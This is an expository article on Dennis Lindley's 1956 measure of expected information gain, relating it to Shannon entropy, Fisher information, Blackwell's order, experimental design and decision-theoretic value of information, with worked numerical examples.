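# Measuring what an experiment is worth: Lindley's information and the free energy principle

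## Experiments, uncertainty and information before 1956

Statisticians often have to choose between experiments before they know how any of them will turn out. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment's worth by how much it would reduce the experimenter's uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. The measure later became a standard tool of experimental design. It is also one term in a longer formula in the free energy principle, a theory of brains and other living systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since 2005.

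Lindley took a rule for revising beliefs from probability theory and a definition of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, then eight years old. Statisticians already had two ways of ranking experiments, and much of the case for a new one rests on where those two fail.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In statistics, an experiment is a procedure whose outcome x has a known probability for each possible value of an unknown θ (theta). The unknown can be a number, such as the share of a population that carries a virus, or whether a hypothesis is true. Two procedures with the same probabilities p(x | θ) count as the same experiment, even if one uses a telescope and the other a questionnaire. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, suggests thinking of each value of θ as a rival theory of where the outcome came from, and leaves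 out costs when comparing experiments.

Before the outcome is in, the experimenter gives each value of θ a probability p(θ), the prior. Afterwards Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior, p(θ | x):

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The factor p(x | θ), viewed as a function of θ with x fixed at the observed outcome, is the likelihood. Values of θ that made the outcome probable gain weight, and the others lose it. The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the outcome, the sum of p(x | θ) p(θ) over all values of θ. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

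Suppose that a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.9, and that a test of it is right 80% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. A positive result then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. A negative result has probability 0.26 and lowers it to 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.9, the same as the prior. This is true of every experiment, so nobody can expect in advance that the evidence will, on average, raise or lower a belief. Experiments differ in how far they spread the posterior around the prior.

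### Entropy and the noisy channel

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a number that would express how uncertain someone is about which of several events will occur, given only their probabilities. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, placed three requirements on it. The number should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely events it should grow with how many there are. And splitting one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged: the uncertainty among events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 should equal that of a fair coin toss plus, half the time, that of a further choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula satisfies all of this:

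H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ)

Shannon named it entropy, after a quantity of the same form in statistical mechanics. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The hypothesis with prior 0.9 has 0.469 bits, or 0.325 nats.

Shannon thought the uniqueness proof unnecessary to the theory and justified the definition by its consequences, the first of which concerns codes. A source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no code that lets the receiver recover the letters can use fewer.

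Shannon's general setting has a source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel that carries the signal and may add noise, and a receiver that reconstructs the message for its destination. Shannon measured how much information gets through by taking the information the source produces and subtracting the uncertainty that remains about what was sent once the signal has arrived. In his example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, over a channel that corrupts one digit in a hundred. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, so the channel conveys 919 bits a second. Counting only the correct digits would give 990 bits a second, but the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. That method would also give 500 bits a second for a channel of pure noise, because half of its digits would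 be right by chance, whereas Shannon's measure gives zero. An observer who could see both ends of the original channel would need a second channel with a capacity of 81 bits a second to send enough corrections to remove nearly all the errors.

The quantity that Shannon computed now goes by the name of mutual information. An experiment has the same form as a noisy channel, with the unknown θ as the thing sent and the outcome x as the thing received:

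I(θ; x) = H(θ) − H(θ | x)

Here H(θ | x) is the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the possible outcomes. In the example, the entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.179 bits after a positive result and rises to 0.890 bits after a negative one. The weighted average is 0.364 bits, so the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits. A single outcome can leave a person less sure than before, but Shannon proved that the average posterior entropy never exceeds the starting entropy, and equals it only when θ and x are independent. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(x) − H(x | θ), the uncertainty about the outcome minus the part due to noise. In the example, this is 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits.

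The analogy between experiments and communication has limits. An engineer usually designs a code for a given channel, whereas a scientist chooses the channel, which is the experiment, but can't control what nature "sends". Shannon's strongest theorems concern long sequences of symbols, but a scientist may test one hypothesis once. Shannon also declared the meaning of messages irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a bit about a trivial matter counts as much as a bit about a serious one.

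### Divergence, and a warning about continuous quantities

Entropy describes one probability distribution. To compare two, Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's definition, and the result bears their names:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When a negative result lowers the prior of 0.9 to a posterior of 0.692, D(posterior ‖ prior) is 0.237 bits, while D(prior ‖ posterior) is 0.179 bits. According to the encyclopedia article *Information Theory*, Alan Turing and his assistant Irving John Good had already used the quantity in wartime codebreaking. Mutual information is a divergence from the joint distribution of θ and x to the distribution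 they would have if they were independent.

That connection is useful because entropy is not an absolute measure of uncertainty when θ is continuous. In the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, from October 1948, Shannon approached the continuous case by dividing the scale into many small regions and letting them shrink. The entropy of the regions then grows without limit, since specifying a point exactly takes infinitely many digits. The usual remedy is to drop the part that grows and keep −∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ, where p is now a density, but the result depends on the units. If someone knows only that a length lies somewhere in a given half-metre, the formula gives −1 bit with lengths in metres and +5.64 bits with lengths in centimetres. Changing the units adds the same constant to each entropy, so the difference between two entropies, and therefore mutual information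 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the same in any units.

### Fisher information

The older way of ranking experiments uses no prior, and Fisher, who invented it, did not want one. In the founding paper of much of modern statistics, Fisher (1922) likened the paradox of "inverse probability", the old name for reasoning by Bayes' theorem, to "an impenetrable jungle" in the way of clear statistical concepts. Priors that express personal belief stayed out of favour among statisticians until around 1950, when they began to recover.

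Fisher's measure starts from the likelihood. If a small change in θ hardly alters the probabilities of the outcomes, no outcome will separate neighbouring values of θ. If it alters them a great deal, the data can pin θ down closely. Fisher information is the squared rate of change of the log-likelihood, averaged over the outcomes that a given θ would produce:

F(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x | θ) / ∂θ)²]

The reciprocal of the Fisher information F(θ) is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of θ. For a single toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, F(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and the information from independent tosses adds up. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 400, so the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 0.05. If θ = 0.9, they give 1,111, and the lower limit is 0.03.

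The Fisher information depends on θ, which is unknown. As Ginebra points out, one experiment can therefore be best for some values of θ and another for the rest. Suppose that θ is the share of people infected with a disease, and that a laboratory can run one perfectly accurate test, either on one person's sample or on a mixture of two people's samples, which comes out positive if either is infected. The single sample has Fisher information 1/[θ(1 − θ)] and the mixture 4/[θ(2 − θ)]. The mixture is more informative when 10% are infected (21.1 against 11.1), but the single sample is more informative when 80% are (6.25 against 4.17). The two are equal at θ = 2/3, so to choose the better test the laboratory would already need to know something about the quantity it wants to estimate.

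Fisher information is also a local measure. It measures how well an experiment can distinguish θ from nearby values, and it requires θ to vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply to a hypothesis that is simply true or false. Kullback and Leibler thought Fisher's concept was quite different from Shannon's, but not unrelated. The two are linked through the divergence between the outcome distributions at θ and θ + δ, which is roughly ½F(θ)δ² nats when δ is small. For a coin with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.0200 nats and the exact divergence is 0.0204.

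### The Blackwell order

David Blackwell, a mathematician then at Howard University, studied a ranking that needs no prior or derivative. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credits the starting idea to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every decision, a person who sees its outcome can achieve any expected losses that the other experiment would allow. Nobody can check this directly, because it covers every conceivable decision. Blackwell's criterion uses only the two experiments' tables of probabilities. Experiment E ranks at least as high as F if someone who has the outcome of E, but does not know θ, can add random noise to it and produce an outcome with exactly the probabilities of F.

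QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture for economists, compares a test that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. Anyone who has the better test can imitate the worse one by running the better test and reversing its result with probability 1/3. The imitation is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The 60% test can't imitate the 80% test, because a person would have to report "positive" with probability 2 after a positive result and −1 after a negative one.

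Such a ranking implies greater usefulness because the owner of the better test can always simulate the worse one and then do whatever its owner would have done. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If E is at least as useful as F for every decision, then some recipe for adding noise must turn E into F. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only when θ has two possible values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reports that Sherman and Stein had since proved it for finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

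Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a short argument for the finite case using a game. One player chooses how to act on the outcomes of F and what losses to attach. The other chooses how to add noise to E, and tries to make the same actions lose no more than they would with F. If E is at least as useful as F for every decision, the second player can always avoid doing worse. The theory of such games then guarantees that a single way of adding noise works against every choice by the first player. This noisy version of E must match F, because otherwise some outcome would be more probable under it than under F for some value of θ, and the first player could win by attaching a loss to only that combination.

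When two experiments stand in this order the verdict is very strong, since it holds for every prior and every purpose. Many pairs do not stand in it. Consider a third test, which never gives a false positive but misses half of the cases in which the hypothesis is true. With the prior of 0.9, the three tests lead to these beliefs:

| Test | Chance of a positive result if true / if false | Probability of the hypothesis after a positive | After a negative |
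|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| Noisy copy, right 60% of the time | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.931 | 0.857 |
| No false positives, misses half | 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 0.818 |

For tests with two results and a hypothesis that is either true or false, Blackwell found a simple way to check whether one test ranks above another. It does if the other's two posteriors lie between its own. The 80% test therefore ranks above its noisy copy, but neither it nor the third test ranks above the other. Someone who will act only above 99% certainty can use the third test but not the 80% test, while someone who will drop the hypothesis if its probability falls below 75% can use only the 80% test.

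Blackwell's paper has a more practical case, in which a researcher knows how common each of two traits is in a population and wants to know whether they occur independently or overlap to some specified degree. The researcher can sample people who have one of the traits, or people who lack it, and check them for the other. If one trait is rarer than the other, and rarer than the absence of either, then sampling the people who have it is better than every alternative, whatever the researcher plans to do with the answer. Suppose that 10% of people have the rare trait and 30% the common one, and that either 3% have both, as independence implies, or 6% do. Among people with the rare trait, the common one then has a frequency of 30% or 60%. Among people without the rare trait, the frequencies are 30% and 26.7%, which are far harder to tell apart. Even in this problem, the order does not rank sampling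 people with the common trait against sampling people without that trait.

With three or more possible values of θ, the order can fail to rank a good experiment above a nearly worthless one. Suppose one experiment comes out positive with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of three theories is true, and another does so with probability 0.49, 0.50 or 0.52. The first does not rank above the second, because adding noise to the first keeps the middle probability halfway between the outer two, which here would be 0.505 rather than 0.50. Few people would hesitate over which experiment to run, so requiring one to be better for every possible decision is stricter than ordinary judgements of what makes a good experiment.

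A scientist who only wants to find out whether the hypothesis is true cannot use Fisher's or Blackwell's work to choose between the 80% test and the one with no false positives. If the scientist had a definite decision to make, comparing expected losses would settle the choice. Pruss (2025), a philosopher, instead compared experiments by how accurate they can be expected to make a person's beliefs. He required the better experiment to win under every proper scoring rule, meaning every way of grading probabilities that gives no incentive to misreport them. This produced Blackwell's order again, with the same pairs left unranked. Ginebra argues that ranking every pair requires committing to a single number, and so to the one aspect of information that matters most. Lindley chose the mutual information between θ and x, and had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather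 to gain knowledge about the world".

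## Lindley's measure of 1956

Lindley treated an experiment as one of Shannon's noisy channels, with the unknown θ as the message and the prior as the probabilities of the possible messages. He thought any theory of the information in an experiment would need a prior. His scheme does not use a list of actions or losses.

### The gain from one outcome and the expected gain

Suppose that the scientist has run the experiment and seen the outcome x. The observed gain is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior:

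g(x) = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ) + Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x)

Nobody knows x when choosing an experiment, so Lindley averaged the observed gain over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its overall probability p(x). The result is the expected information gain:

Σ p(x) g(x) = H(θ) − H(θ | x) = I(θ; x)

Lindley's measure is Shannon's mutual information between the unknown and the outcome. It depends on both the prior and the experiment. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) stresses that it is not a property of any one posterior the experiment produces.

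For the hypothesis with prior 0.9 and the test that is right 80% of the time, the expected gain is 0.105 bits. The two possible results contribute to it very differently:

| Result | Probability of the result | Posterior | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence of posterior from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| Negative | 0.26 | 0.692 | −0.421 | 0.237 |
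| Weighted average | | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

A negative result leaves the scientist less certain than before, so its observed gain is below zero. *Changes in Utility as Information* describes such outcomes as "common to our experience". But the scientist has still learned that the hypothesis is less certain than it seemed. The last column of the table measures this by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is never negative. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) prefers the divergence as a measure of gain for that reason. On this view every outcome brings information, even if it makes a person less certain.

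The two measures rank the results in opposite orders. By the fall in entropy, the positive result is the informative one, because it strengthens an existing belief. By the divergence, the negative result is about four times as informative as the positive one, because it moves the belief further. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) explains what each measure leaves out. The entropy difference only compares how concentrated the two distributions are. The divergence detects that the distribution has changed, but not whether it became more or less concentrated.

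On average the disagreement vanishes. The divergence after the outcome x is

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x) − Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ)

The first sum is minus the entropy of the posterior. In the second sum, only the posterior depends on x, and the posteriors average out to the prior. Averaging the expression over x therefore gives −H(θ | x) + H(θ), which is the expected gain again. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) suggests thinking of the best experiment either as the one that removes the most uncertainty or as the one that changes beliefs the most, and both therefore lead to the same choice. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that this equality does not hold in general for generalised entropies and divergences, such as those of Alfréd Rényi.

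The philosopher Sneed (1967), in *Entropy, Information, and Decision*, gave a practical reading of quantities like a tenth of a bit. Suppose a person wants to know which of several possibilities is true, and can buy truthful answers to questions of the form "is it one of these?" at a fixed price each. With the best plan of questioning, the expected number of questions lies between the entropy in bits and the entropy plus one. This range is not much help for a single hypothesis, which always takes one question, but it is proportionally narrow for many hypotheses. Learning which of 1,000 independent hypotheses are true, each with a prior of 0.9, takes about 469 questions on average. If the person first runs the 80% test on every hypothesis, the expected number falls to about 364, a saving of about 105 questions, or 0.105 per hypothesis.

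### Properties of the expected gain

Shannon's result that uncertainty never rises on average now follows easily, because the expected gain is an average of divergences and no divergence is negative. In Sneed's setting, it is therefore never rational to pay someone to withhold an answer.

Gains also add up over successive experiments. If the first has the outcome x₁ and the second the outcome x₂, then

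I(θ; x₁, x₂) = I(θ; x₁) + I(θ; x₂ | x₁)

The last term is the expected gain from the second experiment, calculated with the first posterior as the new prior and averaged over the first outcome. The equation holds because the right-hand side is H(θ) − H(θ | x₁) + H(θ | x₁) − H(θ | x₁, x₂), and the two middle terms cancel. The expected gain is therefore the same whether the scientist counts the two experiments separately or as one. Statisticians later asked whether Shannon's measure is the only one with this property.

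A second run of the same test can add less information than the first. In the example, the first run has an expected gain of 0.105 bits and the second adds 0.085, for a total of 0.190. Fisher information, by contrast, doubles. Ginebra argues against requiring every measure of information to do the same. Repeating an experiment that reveals θ with certainty adds nothing, so under this requirement its information would have to be zero or infinite.

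Whenever the observations are independent once θ is known, repeating an experiment brings diminishing returns. Writing the gain in terms of the outcome makes the reason visible:

I(θ; x₂ | x₁) = H(x₂ | x₁) − H(x₂ | θ) ≤ H(x₂) − H(x₂ | θ) = I(θ; x₂)

The term H(x₂ | θ) is the noise in the second observation, which the first observation does not reduce. But the first observation makes the second more predictable, so the second provides less information about θ. The two sides differ by the information that x₁ gives about x₂, which is 0.019 bits in the example.

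The returns diminish on average, but a surprising result can make a repetition more valuable. If the first test is positive, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.973 and a second test has an expected gain of only 0.031 bits. If the first test is negative, which is the surprising result, the probability is 0.692 and a second test has an expected gain of 0.239 bits, more than twice that of the first test.

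Without the independence condition, even the average can rise. Suppose that someone encrypts the answer to a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin and reversing the answer if it lands tails. Neither the encrypted answer nor the toss alone gives any information about the original answer, so whichever the scientist sees first is worth 0 bits. The other is then worth 1 bit if both answers were equally likely.

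Summarising the data can never increase the expected gain, and it leaves the gain unchanged if the summary is a sufficient statistic, one that leads to the same posterior as the full data. For two runs of the 80% test, the number of positive results is sufficient. One positive and one negative leave the probability of the hypothesis at 0.9 in either order, so the count keeps all 0.190 bits. A cruder record of whether there was any positive result keeps only 0.157 bits.

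Finally, the expected gain does not depend on how the scientist expresses the unknown. It is the same whether the scientist describes a component by its failure rate or by its average lifetime. When θ is continuous, a change of variable multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio p(θ | x)/p(θ) inside the divergence. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the fall in entropy after a single outcome stays the same only under linear changes of variable, such as a change of units.

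A square's side is between 0 and 1 metre, with all lengths equally likely, and a gauge shows whether it is longer than half a metre. Either reading halves the range and lowers the entropy of the side by 1 bit. The entropy of the area falls by 2 bits if the side is short and does not change if it is long. The prior density of the area is highest near zero, so a reading of "long" excludes that region and leaves a more even distribution over the rest, with the same entropy as the original. The average fall is 1 bit for both side and area, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 1 bit after either reading. So for a continuous unknown, how much a single result reduces uncertainty depends on the choice of scale, but Lindley's average does not.

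### A worked case: measuring a quantity with normal errors

Many measurements fit a simple model in which the unknown is a number θ with a normal prior of variance σ₀², and each observation equals θ plus an independent normal error of variance σ². After n observations, the posterior is normal too, and the reciprocal of its variance is 1/σ₀² + n/σ². The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy gives the expected gain in nats:

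I = ½ ln(1 + nσ₀²/σ²)

With σ₀² = 4 and σ² = 1, one observation yields 0.80 nats, two yield 1.10 and ten yield 1.86. Once n is large, doubling the sample adds about 0.35 nats, or half a bit. The ratio n/σ² is the experiment's Fisher information, so in this model Lindley's measure and Fisher's always rank experiments in the same order, although Lindley's also depends on how much the scientist knew beforehand.

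The posterior variance does not depend on the observed value, so entropy falls by 0.80 nats after any single observation. The divergence varies, from 0.40 nats if the observation falls exactly on the prior mean to 2.0 nats if it falls two standard deviations away from that mean, as measured by its predicted distribution. The average divergence is also 0.80 nats.

Cook (2008), in *How much do you expect to learn from that experiment?*, reports a gain of 0.58 from one observation with unit error and a prior variance of 2.19, which agrees with the formula. This prior puts half of its probability between −1 and 1. Cook also considers a Cauchy prior that does the same but has far heavier tails. The expected gain from the same observation is then more than twice as large, because the Cauchy prior leaves much more uncertainty to remove. Two scientists who agree on the likely range of θ can therefore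 value an experiment very differently if they disagree about how probable extreme values are.

The link to Fisher information extends beyond normal errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues recall Lindley's 1961 result that if θ has only two possible values, equally likely and close together, the expected gain is roughly proportional to the Fisher information times the squared distance between the two values. For example, a single toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6 has an expected gain of only 0.005 nats.

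### Comparing experiments without fixing a prior

Given a specific prior, Lindley's measure ranks any two experiments, including pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. One such pair is the 80% test and the test that never gives a false positive but misses half of the true cases. At a prior of 0.9, the 80% test has the higher expected gain, 0.105 bits against 0.093, so a scientist who starts with that prior has a reason to choose it. At a prior of 0.5, the other test has the higher expected gain, 0.311 bits against 0.278. The two tests have the same expected gain at a prior of about 0.68.

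Lindley also ranked one experiment above another when its expected gain is at least as large for every prior. Blackwell's order covers every prior too, but it also requires the better experiment to be at least as good for every possible decision. Any experiment that ranks higher in Blackwell's order also ranks higher in Lindley's, because the worse experiment is equivalent to the better one with added noise, and adding noise never increases the expected gain. For example, the noisy copy of the 80% test that is right 60% of the time has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits.

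A test can have the larger expected gain at every prior and still be worse for a particular decision. Suppose one test reveals the truth 28% of the time and otherwise gives no result. Its expected gain is 0.28 times the entropy of the prior, because it removes all of the uncertainty in 28% of cases and none in the rest. At a prior of 0.9 that is 0.131 bits, against 0.105 for the test that is right 80% of the time. At a prior of 0.5 it is 0.280 bits, against 0.278. A general result in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024) implies that the all-or-nothing test has the larger gain at every prior between 0 and 1. Yet someone who starts at 0.5 and has to guess whether the hypothesis is true will be right 80% of the time with the 80% test and only 64% of the time with the all-or-nothing test.

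The all-or-nothing test ranks above the 80% test in Blackwell's order only if it reveals the truth at least 60% of the time. At 60%, its user can match the 80% test by reporting the truth when the test reveals it and tossing a coin otherwise, which is right in 60% of cases plus half of the remaining 40%. Between 28% and 60%, the all-or-nothing test provides more information than the 80% test whatever the prior, but is less useful for some decisions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) attributes such gaps to Blackwell's order depending on more than the amount of information. Entropy weights occasional certainty heavily, while a person who must act in every case may prefer moderate evidence each time.

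Another way to remove the dependence on the prior is to use the prior that makes the expected gain largest. Shannon called this maximum the capacity of a channel, and Ginebra includes it among the valid measures of the information in an experiment. The capacity is 0.278 bits for the 80% test, reached at a prior of 0.5, and 0.322 bits for the test without false positives, reached at 0.4. Capacity ranks every pair of experiments, but a scientist with a prior of 0.9 who relied on it would choose the test with the smaller expected gain. Requiring the ranking to hold for every prior avoids that mistake but leaves many pairs unranked.

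### Designing experiments and deciding when to stop

Lindley's rule was to run the available experiment with the largest expected gain. The prior entropy is the same for every experiment, so this means choosing the one with the lowest expected posterior entropy. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* therefore leaves out the prior entropy and scores an experiment by the negative entropy of the posterior it leads to.

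Suppose a researcher can divide ten measurements between two groups to learn the average of each. The two averages have independent normal priors with variance 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 1. The best division is five and five, with an expected gain of 1.79 nats. If earlier work had already reduced the variance of the second average to 0.2, the best division would be seven and three. By the formula that Ebrahimi and colleagues derive, the best division leaves both averages equally uncertain.

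Lindley's measure also shows how much information is lost by stopping an experiment early. In another example, a life test, an engineer switches on 25 components and records when each one fails, to learn a constant failure rate. If the engineer stops before all of them have failed, the expected gain depends on the number of failures seen, not on the number of components running. With an exponential prior on the failure rate, five failures yield 1.03 nats and all 25 yield 1.78. On average, the fifth failure arrives after about 6% of the time it takes for all 25 components to fail, and by then the engineer has more than half of the information. The measure does not account for time, so the engineer has to decide separately whether the remaining information is worth the wait.

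In a sequential experiment, the scientist decides after each result whether to continue. Someone with a decision to make would stop when further data would cost more than they could save. For someone who wants knowledge, Lindley proposed continuing until the entropy of the posterior falls to a level fixed in advance. The sample size then depends on the results, since more observations are needed to reach that level when the data are misleading or contradictory.

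When θ has two possible values, this rule is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Wald's test stops when the ratio of the two likelihoods crosses an upper or a lower limit. Lindley's rule does the same because the entropy is low only when the probability of the hypothesis is close to 0 or 1, so a limit on the entropy sets an upper and a lower limit on the probability. Suppose the scientist will stop at 0.081 bits, which corresponds to 99% certainty in either direction. Each positive result of the 80% test multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by four, and each negative result divides them by four. Starting from odds of 9 to 1, the scientist stops as soon as the positives outnumber the negatives by two, or the negatives outnumber the positives by five. A RAND Corporation study, *Information theory and alternate hypothesis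 tests* (1966), later used Lindley's average to derive new results about Wald's test.

### Information about the next observation

Scientists often care less about θ than about what they will observe next. A manufacturer, for example, may want to know how long the next component will last, and care about the average lifetime only because it helps predict that. The same definition applies with a future observation y in place of θ, and the expected gain is then I(x; y). Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when observations are independent once θ is known, the data never provide more information about y than about θ.

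The proof uses the addition rule twice, splitting the information that the data x give about θ and y together:

I(x; θ, y) = I(x; θ) + I(x; y | θ) = I(x; y) + I(x; θ | y)

Under the independence condition, x provides no further information about y once θ is known, so I(x; y | θ) is zero. Since the last term cannot be negative, I(x; y) is at most I(x; θ). The first equation also shows that I(x; θ) is all the information the data provide about the parameter and the future observation together, so maximising Lindley's measure already takes both into account.

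An experiment can provide much more information about a hypothesis or parameter than about the next result. One run of the 80% test provides 0.105 bits about the hypothesis but only 0.019 bits about the result of a second run. In the normal model with σ₀² = 4 and σ² = 1, one observation provides 0.80 nats about θ and 0.51 nats about the next observation, while two observations provide 1.10 and 0.62 nats. As the sample grows, the information about θ increases without limit, but the information about the next observation cannot exceed 0.80 nats because earlier data cannot predict that observation's own error.

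The best experiment for estimating the parameters is therefore not always the best for prediction. In the case with ten measurements and two groups with equal priors, a researcher who only wants to predict the next measurement in the first group should put all ten there. Compared with the even division, this raises the information about that measurement from 0.27 to 0.30 nats, but lowers the information about the two averages from 1.79 to 1.20. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found a small gain for prediction and a larger loss for the parameters across the predictions they considered. They recommend the best design for the parameters to anyone interested in both parameters and prediction.

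Their inequality can fail when the observations share a source of error. Suppose half of the error variance in the normal model comes from a badly calibrated instrument, which shifts all the measurements by the same unknown amount. Even an unlimited number of measurements then gives no more than 1.10 nats about θ, as much as two measurements with independent errors, because averaging does not remove the shared error. But the shared error helps predict the next reading of the same instrument. A single measurement provides 0.83 nats about the next one, but still only 0.80 about θ.

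## From information to utility, 1959 onward

Lindley deliberately left actions and losses out of his measure. But most people who pay for a test want to use the result, and experiments with the same expected information gain can differ greatly in value to someone making a decision. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published a method for calculating that value. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have since worked out how this value relates to Lindley's measure.

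### The value of sample information

Let U(θ, d) be the utility of making decision d when the unknown has the value θ. For a person with beliefs p, the best decision has an expected utility of

V(p) = max_d Σ p(θ) U(θ, d)

The person can decide now, or see the outcome of an experiment first. The value of sample information is the difference in expected utility:

Σ p(x) V(p(θ | x)) − V(p(θ))

Suppose that acting on the hypothesis with prior 0.9 earns $100 if it is true and loses $400 if it is false, while doing nothing earns nothing. Acting without a test has an expected gain of $90 − $40 = $50. After a positive result from the 80% test, the person would still act. After a negative result, the probability falls to 0.692 and acting would lose $54 on average, so doing nothing is better. The test raises the expected gain to $64, so it is worth $14. If a wrong decision to act cost only $100, the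 person would act after either result, and the same test would be worth nothing.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also valued each outcome by using the posterior to compare the best decision after that outcome with the decision the person would have made without it. With $400 at stake, the positive result is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision, and the negative result is worth $54. Since a negative result has a probability of 0.26, the average is again $14.

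### Free evidence

The value of sample information can be zero but never negative. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone thinking of betting on a horse could work out its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both probabilities are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the probability based on more evidence.

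Good's answer was that evidence leads to better decisions on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. The posteriors average out to the prior, so for any fixed decision, the expected utility before the experiment equals the average of the expected utilities after it. Someone who ignores the outcome has to make one decision for all outcomes, while someone who looks can pick the best decision for each, so their expected utility is at least as high whatever the outcome. The two do equally well only if a single decision is best for every outcome. This condition is much weaker than the one for Lindley's measure to be zero, which is that the outcome is independent of θ.

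Ayer's puzzle was about evidence a person already has, but Good's proof is about evidence still to be gathered. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the proof covers Ayer's case too, as long as looking takes almost no time or effort.

Several people discovered the theorem. Torsell describes a two-page proof by Frank Ramsey and an independent one that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Brian Skyrms found Ramsey's proof in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, made a closely related argument in 1931. She showed that a person making a series of bets has a total expected gain at least as large when they know more about the events.

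Free evidence can still mislead. Suppose the 80% test first comes out negative, so the person decides to do nothing, and two further runs are positive. The probability of the hypothesis is then 0.973, which makes the change of mind after the first result a mistake with an expected cost of $86. In *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984), the statistician Morris DeGroot called this kind of reassessment "retrospective information" and showed that it can be negative. But nobody can predict its direction. Right after the negative result, the person values the change of mind at $54, which is also the average of all possible later reassessments.

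### Other measures of uncertainty

In 1962 DeGroot proposed a definition that covers both Lindley's measure and the value of sample information. It starts from any concave function that measures how uncertain a set of beliefs is. The function is concave if a mixture of two sets of beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. The information in an experiment is the uncertainty of the prior minus the expected uncertainty of the posterior. This difference cannot be negative, because the prior is a mixture of the possible posteriors.

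Every decision problem defines a measure of uncertainty, the expected loss from not knowing θ. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes that, conversely, every suitably regular measure of uncertainty comes from some decision problem. DeGroot concluded that there is no sharp line between measures of information that use a utility function and those that seem to need only probabilities, since choosing a measure of uncertainty amounts to choosing a utility function.

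DeGroot gave three examples, which rank experiments differently. The table shows this by comparing the 80% test with a much weaker one, here called the alarm test, which never gives a false alarm but detects only 10% of the cases in which the hypothesis is false. In the table, θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and the prior is 0.9.

| Task | Best choice | Uncertainty | Information in the 80% test | Information in the alarm test |
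|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate θ, with a penalty equal to the squared error | The mean | Variance | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Report a probability distribution, for a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth | One's actual beliefs | Entropy | 0.105 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Guess θ, for a reward of 1 if correct | The most probable value | Chance that the best guess is wrong | 0 | 0.010 |

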